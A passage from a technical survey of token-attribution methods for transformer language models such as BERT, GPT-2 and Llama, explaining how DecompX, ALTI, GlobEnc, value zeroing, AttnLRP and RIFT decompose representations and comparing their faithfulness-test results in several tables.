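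Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by postponing the reduction to the end. They represent each token i in each layer as a sum of vectors, x_i = Σ_k x_(i←k), where x_(i←k) is the part that comes from input token k. In the first layer's input, token i consists entirely of its own part. Attention then updates each part separately:

z_(i←k) = Σ_h Σ_j α^h(i,j) · x_(j←k) W^h

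where h runs over the heads and W^h combines a head's value matrix with its output projection. The weights α come from the model's normal run. The residual connection adds x_(i←k) to this part, and layer normalization acts on each part with the standard deviation held at its original value, as in the 2021 decomposition.

Biases need a separate rule because they are learned vectors that the model adds regardless of the input, so no token is their source. Without them, the parts would no longer sum to the model's actual representation, so DecompX divides each bias b among the tokens in proportion to |b · z_k|, the absolute dot product of the bias with each token's part. Parts get more of the bias if they are longer or more closely aligned with it, in the same or the opposite direction. This rule is a convention, and Modarressi and colleagues say that others are possible. The choice of rule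 has little effect on the ranking of tokens, but it sets the zero point that separates positive from negative scores.

The feed-forward network multiplies its input by a matrix, applies an activation function g to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. Only g is nonlinear. If an entry's total input is s, DecompX replaces g with a straight line through the origin and the point (s, g(s)). The slope of the line is g(s)/s, so a token that supplied s_k of the input receives

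s_k · g(s)/s

These amounts add up to exactly g(s). The same rule works for the classification head, the small network that turns BERT's final [CLS] vector into one logit (score) per class. Each token thus makes a positive or negative contribution to each class's logit, and these contributions sum to the logit.

### The same split from integrated gradients

In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) used integrated gradients to derive a rule for g and extend norm-based analysis to the whole layer. This method moves all inputs together from a baseline to their actual values and adds up each input's effect along the way. They call DecompX's rule a coarse linear approximation and describe their own as free of approximation.

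At this step, however, the two rules are the same. With a baseline of zero and a total input s = s_1 + … + s_n that is not itself zero, integrated gradients assigns to part k

s_k · ∫₀¹ g′(t·s) dt = s_k · (g(s) − g(0)) / s = s_k · g(s)/s

because g(0) = 0 for the activation functions in these models. The methods still treat biases differently: Kobayashi and colleagues keep them as a separate term, while DecompX shares them out. The formula also makes the numerical integration that Kobayashi and colleagues used unnecessary, although storing a vector for every pair of tokens remains expensive.

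The agreement doesn't make the split correct. For example, a ReLU, an activation function that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, might receive 3 from one token and −4 from another. The total is −1, so the output and the slope are both 0, and both tokens get a score of zero. But without the second token the output would have been 3, so the second token suppressed the first, and neither method's scores show this. BERT uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, for which the same inputs get scores of about 0.48 and −0.63. These are also far smaller than the change of more than 3 that removing the second token would cause.

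The Shapley value, which averages each part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added, would give 1.5 and −1.5 in the ReLU case. Kobayashi and colleagues tried Shapley values on ten short sentences in BERT-tiny and found overall results similar to those from integrated gradients, so this kind of suppression may not change the overall results much. But with only 15 tokens, the Shapley calculation took more than 15 minutes, while integrated gradients took under a second.

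### What the feed-forward network does to context

A feed-forward network brings in no information from other tokens, but it can change how much each earlier contribution counts by amplifying some parts of the mixture and suppressing others. Kobayashi and colleagues compared each layer's matrix of norms before and after the network, and measured the change as one minus the rank correlation. On 992 Wikipedia excerpts, the change averaged 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. It was largest in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2.

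The token pairs that the network amplified most were often pieces of one word or parts of a fixed expression, such as "soap" and "opera". In "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]", the network in BERT's last layer strengthened the contribution of "Tokyo" to the masked position. Frequent co-occurrence doesn't explain the pattern, since its correlation with amplification was only 0.06 to 0.14 in BERT. The linguistic categories are less certain, because only one author labelled the pairs.

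The rest of the layer then reversed much of the change. In most layers, the vector on the residual connection was more than twice as long as the network's output. Layer normalization also tended to shrink the few dimensions in which that output was largest. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of dimensions that normalization scales down most, the network's average effect dropped to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2.

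This may explain why GlobEnc and ALTI are useful even though they omit the network. The omission can still do harm, because small changes can accumulate over layers. DecompX became less faithful on most datasets when Modarressi and colleagues removed the network.

### When a token only steers attention

All these methods treat the attention weights as fixed, so they trace what passes through the value vectors but don't explain why a head attended where it did. Suppose a prompt lists "river: M" and "stone: K" and then asks which letter goes with "river". The word "river" in the question may serve only to direct attention to the right record, while "M" supplies the answer. These methods would then attribute the answer to "M" and little or none of it to "river", even though replacing "river" with "stone" in the question would change the answer. Norms and value zeroing have the same limitation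 within a layer.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can avoid this limitation. It starts with the logit and passes it backwards through the model, dividing it at each step among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. Early versions for transformers also held attention weights constant. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains that AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not. Where the model multiplies an attention weight by a value, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys, and from there to the tokens that produced them.

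For the softmax, AttnLRP multiplies each input by its gradient. If a_i is the score that enters the softmax, α_i the resulting weight and R_i the relevance that the weight received, this works out to

a_i · (R_i − α_i Σ_j R_j)

A token that affects the attention weights can therefore receive credit, but how the credit is divided depends on further conventions, such as the equal split between weight and value. Adding the same constant to every score in a row also changes the relevance of individual scores under this formula, even though the attention weights stay the same. The rule also fails to preserve the total relevance. Arras and colleagues defend this by arguing that a softmax produces nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so some of the relevance belongs to the function itself, much like a bias.

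AttnLRP thus addresses the objection that steering gets no credit, but it doesn't establish how much credit steering should get. Methods that hold attention fixed address the narrower question of which tokens supplied the content that the model moved.

### Decoder language models

GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX were first tested on encoders such as BERT, in which each token can attend to the whole text. Most current language models are decoders, which predict the next token and let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) adapted ALTI to decoders as ALTI-Logit.

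In GPT-2 and similar decoders, residual connections carry the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks to the end of the network, where their sum forms the vector used for prediction. The logit for a candidate word is the dot product of that vector, after a final normalization, with the word's output vector, so each block's contribution to the logit is also a dot product. ALTI-Logit divides each attention block's contribution among the positions it drew on, then uses ALTI's matrices from the layers below to trace those positions back to input tokens. Unlike ALTI's scores, the resulting scores can be positive or negative, and they can explain why a model preferred one verb form to another.

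ALTI-Logit does not divide the feed-forward contributions among the input tokens, so the token scores sum to the logit only when those contributions are added. DecompX divides them, but Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to evaluate it on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues extended ALTI-Logit to the Llama models but not to BERT, which applies normalization after each block and would require a substantial redesign of the method.

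*Information Flow Routes* (2024) uses contributions of this kind to extract a graph of the most important connections behind a prediction. *The Same But Different* (2024), which applied the method to multilingual models, notes that unlike path patching, a technique that swaps internal activations between two runs, it doesn't need minimal pairs (inputs that differ in one controlled respect). But its graphs tend to be larger and to include components that serve many purposes.

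In decoders, rollout favours early tokens because more positions can attend to them, as Abnar and Zuidema anticipated in 2020. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) quantify this bias in *RIFT*. In a 28-layer decoder, 28 routes lead to the final position from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10^27 from the token 100 positions before it. Even if most of these routes are weak, their sum can be large. Attention flow has a similar bias, because flow from an earlier token can enter the final position through more links. In 383 of 384 prompts for Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest.

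RIFT instead scores a token by its single best route to the answer position. A link's resistance is one divided by its strength in the rollout matrix, and the token's score is the inverse of the lowest total resistance along any route. A residual connection has a resistance between 1 and 2, while a link to another token with an attention weight of 0.01 has a resistance of 200, so one weak link rules out a route. In tests that replaced tokens and measured the effect on the answer, RIFT did far better than rollout or attention flow.

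In 94 to 100% of prompts, depending on the dataset, the best route from the token that held the answer to the final position was a single jump. Jin and colleagues suggest that models retrieve content through a few strong connections, but they call this a hypothesis and did not test the routes by intervening on them. Their method uses raw attention weights, and replacing these with value-vector norms did not clearly improve it. At least for short retrieval prompts in models of up to four billion parameters, how a method combines routes may matter more than how it measures each link.

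## How the scores are tested for faithfulness, and what the tests found

Nobody knows how much of each word a model mixes into a representation, so there is no correct answer to check an attribution against. Researchers compare attributions with stand-ins, such as gradients or the effect of deleting a word, and each group has chosen its own. The main results for GlobEnc, ALTI, value zeroing and DecompX date from 2022 and 2023 and come from BERT and models of similar size.

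### Agreement with gradients

Modarressi and colleagues judged GlobEnc by whether it ranks words in the same order as a gradient-based score. For each word, they multiplied the entries of its input vector by the gradient of the correct class's score and took the length of the result. They then computed the rank correlation between these lengths and the attributions for BERT's final [CLS] vector. These are the averages on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with rollout combining the layers in every case:

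| What each layer's scores include | Rank correlation with gradients |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | -0.11 |
| Attention weights, with a fixed half for the residual connection | -0.24 |
| Norms | 0.44 |
| Norms, with the residual connection | 0.73 |
| Norms, with the residual connection and first layer normalization | -0.21 |
| Norms, with the residual connection and both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

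The correlation probably drops to -0.21 because the two normalizations partly cancel, so including only one distorts the norms. Without rollout, GlobEnc's scores for the last layer correlated with gradients at only 0.41.

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues object to using gradient-based scores as the standard for faithfulness, because these scores disagree considerably with one another. GlobEnc's correlation of 0.77 with one gradient-based score shows that it reproduces that score well, but this is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the gradient-based score is itself faithful.

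### Deleting and masking words

Deletion tests don't depend on a second attribution method. If an attribution is faithful, removing the words it ranks highest should change the prediction, and keeping only those words should preserve it. Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI with one measure for each expectation. If f is the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted for text x, then

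comprehensiveness = 1/(|B|+1) · Σ_(k∈B) [f(x) − f(x without its top k%)]

sufficiency = 1/(|B|+1) · Σ_(k∈B) [f(x) − f(only the top k% of x)]

where B contains the percentages 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and |B| is how many there are. High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency.

For DecompX, Modarressi and colleagues used AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. This is the mean fall in the predicted class's probability over N texts:

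AOPC(K) = 1/N · Σ_i [p(x_i) − p(x_i with its top K% masked)]

They averaged it over several values of K and replaced words with [MASK] instead of deleting them. The table gives results for BERT on SST-2 and, for AOPC, also on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference:

| Method | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 (higher is better) | Sufficiency, SST-2 (lower is better) | AOPC, SST-2 (higher is better) | AOPC, MNLI (higher is better) |
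|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | – | – |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.307 | 0.498 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.340 | 0.579 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.416 | 0.515 |
| DecompX | – | – | 0.627 | 0.703 |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC figures cannot be compared with each other because the two groups removed words differently and in different amounts. On SST-2, however, both groups ranked the methods they both tested in the same order.

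ALTI's advantage over norms comes mostly from scoring a vector by its closeness to the output. Ferrando and colleagues found that this change alone, still with Euclidean distance, raised comprehensiveness on SST-2 from 0.134 to 0.300. Switching to Manhattan distance added only 0.017. They also found that ALTI's rankings were more consistent than those of gradient methods across ten BERT models that differ only in their random starting points. This is weaker evidence, since models that make the same predictions may still compute them differently.

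DecompX's lead depends heavily on including the classification head. Without the head, its AOPC on SST-2 fell from 0.627 to 0.288, below both ALTI and GlobEnc. Removing the feed-forward network instead reduced it to 0.494. The way AOPC works probably explains much of the drop from removing the head. AOPC tracks the probability of one class, so masking a word that counted against that class raises the probability and lowers the score. DecompX can distinguish such a word from one that supported the class, but ALTI and GlobEnc can't. The head mattered less on MNLI, where AOPC was 0.591 without it and 0.601 without the feed-forward network.

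DecompX also did best in the reverse test, in which Modarressi and colleagues kept only the 10% of tokens that each method ranked highest. Accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.89% by 2.64 points with DecompX, 7.34 points with the best competing vector-based method, and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

### Three tests on grammatical agreement

Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on sentences in which a single known word determines the answer. They took 4,276 examples from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, and used half for testing. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the cue word "pictures" makes "do" correct and "does" wrong. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time before fine-tuning on such sentences and 99% afterwards.

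The first test measured the share of each layer's score for [MASK] that goes to the cue word. Value zeroing gave the cue a larger share than the other context-mixing measures did, across all layers. Raw attention weights gave it a smaller share than random scores would. Norms did much better than weights, but adding the residual connection and first normalization made the cue seem almost irrelevant.

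Since BERT is nearly always right and only the cue determines the answer, BERT must use the cue somewhere. But the cue's information could reach [MASK] through another word, so [MASK] may not draw on the cue directly in every layer. Cue alignment therefore mainly measures plausibility, as Mohebbi and colleagues acknowledge.

Next they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts "singular" or "plural" from the [MASK] vector in each layer. They expected the probe to be more accurate in layers where a good measure gives the cue a higher score. Before fine-tuning, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and cue score across layers was 0.65 for value zeroing, 0.52 for norms, 0.10 for raw attention, and -0.96 for the gradient score that multiplies gradients by inputs.

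That correlation rests on only 12 layers. It also compares different quantities, because a probe reads all the information accumulated in a vector, whereas value zeroing measures what one layer adds. A layer could add nothing about the cue and still have an excellent probe score because earlier layers had supplied the information. For a similar reason, the gradient result is weaker evidence against gradient scores than it looks. Gradient scores for the cue are higher in layers nearer the input and probe performance is higher nearer the output, so a strong negative correlation is almost inevitable. Better evidence for value zeroing is that, after fine-tuning, the probe improved sharply at layers 4 and 9, where value zeroing also showed more use of the cue.

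Their third test addressed faithfulness directly. They blanked out one token at a time, measured the fall in the correct word's probability, and correlated these falls with each method's scores for the whole model, using rollout for everything except gradients:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Norms | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
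| GlobEnc | -0.01 | -0.09 |
| Raw attention weights | -0.10 | -0.07 |

Value zeroing scored highest, but its correlation of 0.31 is still weak. This may be partly because most words in these sentences have almost no effect on the choice between "do" and "does", so much of the ranking the methods had to match is close to noise.

Modarressi and colleagues criticise this test because blanking out one word at a time misses interactions between words. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective may leave the sentiment unchanged, so both appear unimportant. This problem is serious for film reviews but less so for agreement sentences, because BLiMP is designed so that only one word determines the answer. Modarressi and colleagues also tested value zeroing with rollout on SST-2 and MNLI, using RoBERTa. It performed poorly, though they acknowledge that differences in set-up may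 have contributed. Value zeroing may work well within a layer but lose accuracy when rollout combines its scores across layers.

### Where the results conflict

The results conflict most for GlobEnc, whose scores correlate at 0.77 with gradients on SST-2 but at about zero with the effect of blanking out words in agreement sentences. The tasks differ, and so does the vector under study ([CLS] for SST-2, [MASK] for agreement). But gradient-based scores also predicted the effect of blanking out words less well than value zeroing did, so a method that closely matches gradients may still do poorly on the blank-out test.

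ALTI beat integrated gradients on every dataset in its own paper, but in the DecompX paper it lost to them on MNLI, scoring 0.515 against 0.579. These results are compatible because Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI only on single texts. In the DecompX paper, ALTI beat integrated gradients on both single-text datasets and lost on both text-pair datasets. Ferrando and colleagues' conclusion that ALTI does best across tasks was therefore too broad.

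The two groups also disagree about the second layer normalization. Including it raised GlobEnc's result from -0.21 to 0.77, but Ferrando and colleagues found that adding it to ALTI had a negligible effect. They report comprehensiveness on SST-2 of 0.134 for norms with only the first normalization and 0.174 for GlobEnc, which includes both. The second normalization also helped norms on two sets of longer reviews, though not on verb agreement. The groups' findings seem to differ because the second normalization corrects a distortion that affects norms much more than ALTI's distances.

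### Problems with the tests, and proposed remedies

Deleting words produces unfamiliar text, so a prediction may change even if the missing words did not matter. Masking words instead reduces this problem for BERT, which was pretrained on text containing [MASK], but a sentence that is mostly masks is still unusual.

One remedy is to train a new model on the shortened texts, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Modarressi and colleagues kept the top 20% of tokens for single texts and 40% for pairs, and trained a BERT model on those alone. On SST-2 it reached 92.2% with the tokens selected by DecompX, 88.3% with ALTI, 72.4% with GlobEnc and 64.6% with integrated gradients. GlobEnc thus beat integrated gradients, reversing their order under AOPC, and on MNLI ALTI caught up with integrated gradients (74.2% against 73.9%). However, a new model can succeed with words that the original model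 ignored, so the test shows that the selected words are informative, but not that the original model relied on them.

Deletion tests may also favour methods that work by deletion. Ferrando and colleagues mention this concern, though it doesn't affect their comparison of ALTI with gradients. It matters more for value zeroing, which removes a token's value vector and does best at predicting the effect of removing the whole token.

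Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared methods that score passages in a prompt. In Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, they found signs that methods do better on tests that resemble how they compute their scores. On Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT, which approximates the effect of leaving out one passage, usually came first when the test removed the top-scoring passage. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random removals, always came first when the test was to predict the effects of random removals. TracLLM did best on Qwen3-8B when the test measured whether the model still answered correctly.

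They also found that attributions changed after fine-tuning taught a model what some of the passages contained. The overlap between rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. They consider this a failure, since the passages support the answer as much as before. That is right if the aim is to find supporting evidence, but if it is to find what the answer depends on, a passage should score lower once the model already knows the fact it states, because the model then depends on it less.

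Another limitation of AOPC is that the highest achievable score depends on the model. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two linear models of four inputs. With all inputs set to 1, the inputs contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. These attributions are exactly right, yet removing the inputs in order of importance gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second depends mostly on one input. In real language models, the highest achievable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset.

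Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each text's score by the lowest and highest values that any ordering of its words could achieve:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Finding the exact limits requires trying every ordering, so they did this only for texts of up to 12 words and used an approximate search for longer ones. Rescaling can't change which method scores best on a single text. It can change the average over many texts, and it substantially changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. DecompX's scores of 0.627 on SST-2 and 0.453 on QNLI, a question-answering dataset, therefore don't show that it explains sentiment better than question answering.

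A different approach keeps or zeroes each word's input vector at random, using the word's attribution score as the probability of keeping it. This avoids a sharp cut-off, but Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that it can keep more words for one method than for another even when both rank the words identically. If one method scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first keeps three words on average and the second keeps one. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected number of words.

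The test has two versions. In one, the model recomputes its attention weights for the altered text. In the other, it keeps the original weights, so the result mainly reflects the content that the altered words carried. The second version is fairer for norms, value zeroing and DecompX, which hold attention fixed, but it can't show whether a word mattered because it changed the attention weights.

### Tests on decoder language models

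Huang and Chan ran their corrected tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and included value zeroing among the methods. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well when the test removed important words, but no method dominated when the test kept them. The DePass method carries a separate vector for each token through the model, much as DecompX does. *DePass* (2025) also reports that all methods were comparable when only the top tokens remained, with attention-based ones slightly ahead. Most methods find the few words that a prediction depends on, so tests that keep those words hardly separate the methods.

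*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports a clearer difference, with low or negative sufficiency for integrated gradients and attention-based scores. But it used the kind of random removal that Huang and Chan criticise, so differences in average score may account for some of the gap. Nearly every method in this literature ranks first in the paper that introduces it. For example, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares its method with rollout and Information Flow Routes on Llama-3.1-8B and reports that only its own stayed faithful across different kinds of task.

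Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, used input flipping on GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, with 300 sentences. They set the tokens' input vectors to zero one after another, once from most to least important and once in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two curves of the target word's probability. A larger area is better:

| Method | Area between the curves | Sentences with a positive area |
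|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random order | -0.001 | 49% |

UNPACK, the paper's own method, passes credit backwards through queries, keys and values. CP-LRP is a version of AttnLRP that holds attention weights fixed. It scores lower than AttnLRP, which is some evidence that attributions are more faithful when tokens get credit for their effect on attention weights.

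A method can do well on input flipping by finding the words that matter to the model in general, without explaining a particular prediction. Information Flow Routes nearly tied with UNPACK for the top result, even though its scores are never negative and don't depend on which word the model is predicting. Chen and colleagues found the difference in another experiment, using prompts that mention three different names. Information Flow Routes gave the third name 7.2% of the credit whether the target was that name or another one. AttnLRP gave it 54.5% when it was the target and -4.3% when it was not.

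Prompt shortening gives a more practical comparison. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FrugalPrompt*, ranked the tokens of a prompt with GlobEnc or DecompX, deleted the lowest-ranked ones and gave the rest to a larger model. With OpenAI's o3-mini and half of the tokens, the results were:

| Tokens kept | Sentiment accuracy | Mathematical problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.7% | 96.1% |
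| Top half by GlobEnc | 93.2% | 33.2% |
| Top half by DecompX | 64.1% | 53.3% |
| Random half | 88.6–89.3% | 1.1–5.8% |

For sentiment, keeping the half of the words that DecompX ranked highest worked far worse than keeping a random half, and even worse than keeping the half it ranked lowest (69.6%). This is hard to reconcile with its strong results on SST-2. The cause may be that its scores are signed. If they measure support for one class, keeping the highest-scoring words can discard words that support the other. For mathematics, DecompX did better than GlobEnc.

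These figures provide little evidence about faithfulness in o3-mini, because the scores came from a BERT model with 110 million parameters. Raiyan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether words that matter to the small model also matter to the large one. Some of the sentiment accuracy may also come from memorized test data or clues in the remaining words, since accuracy was almost 90% with a random half of the prompt.
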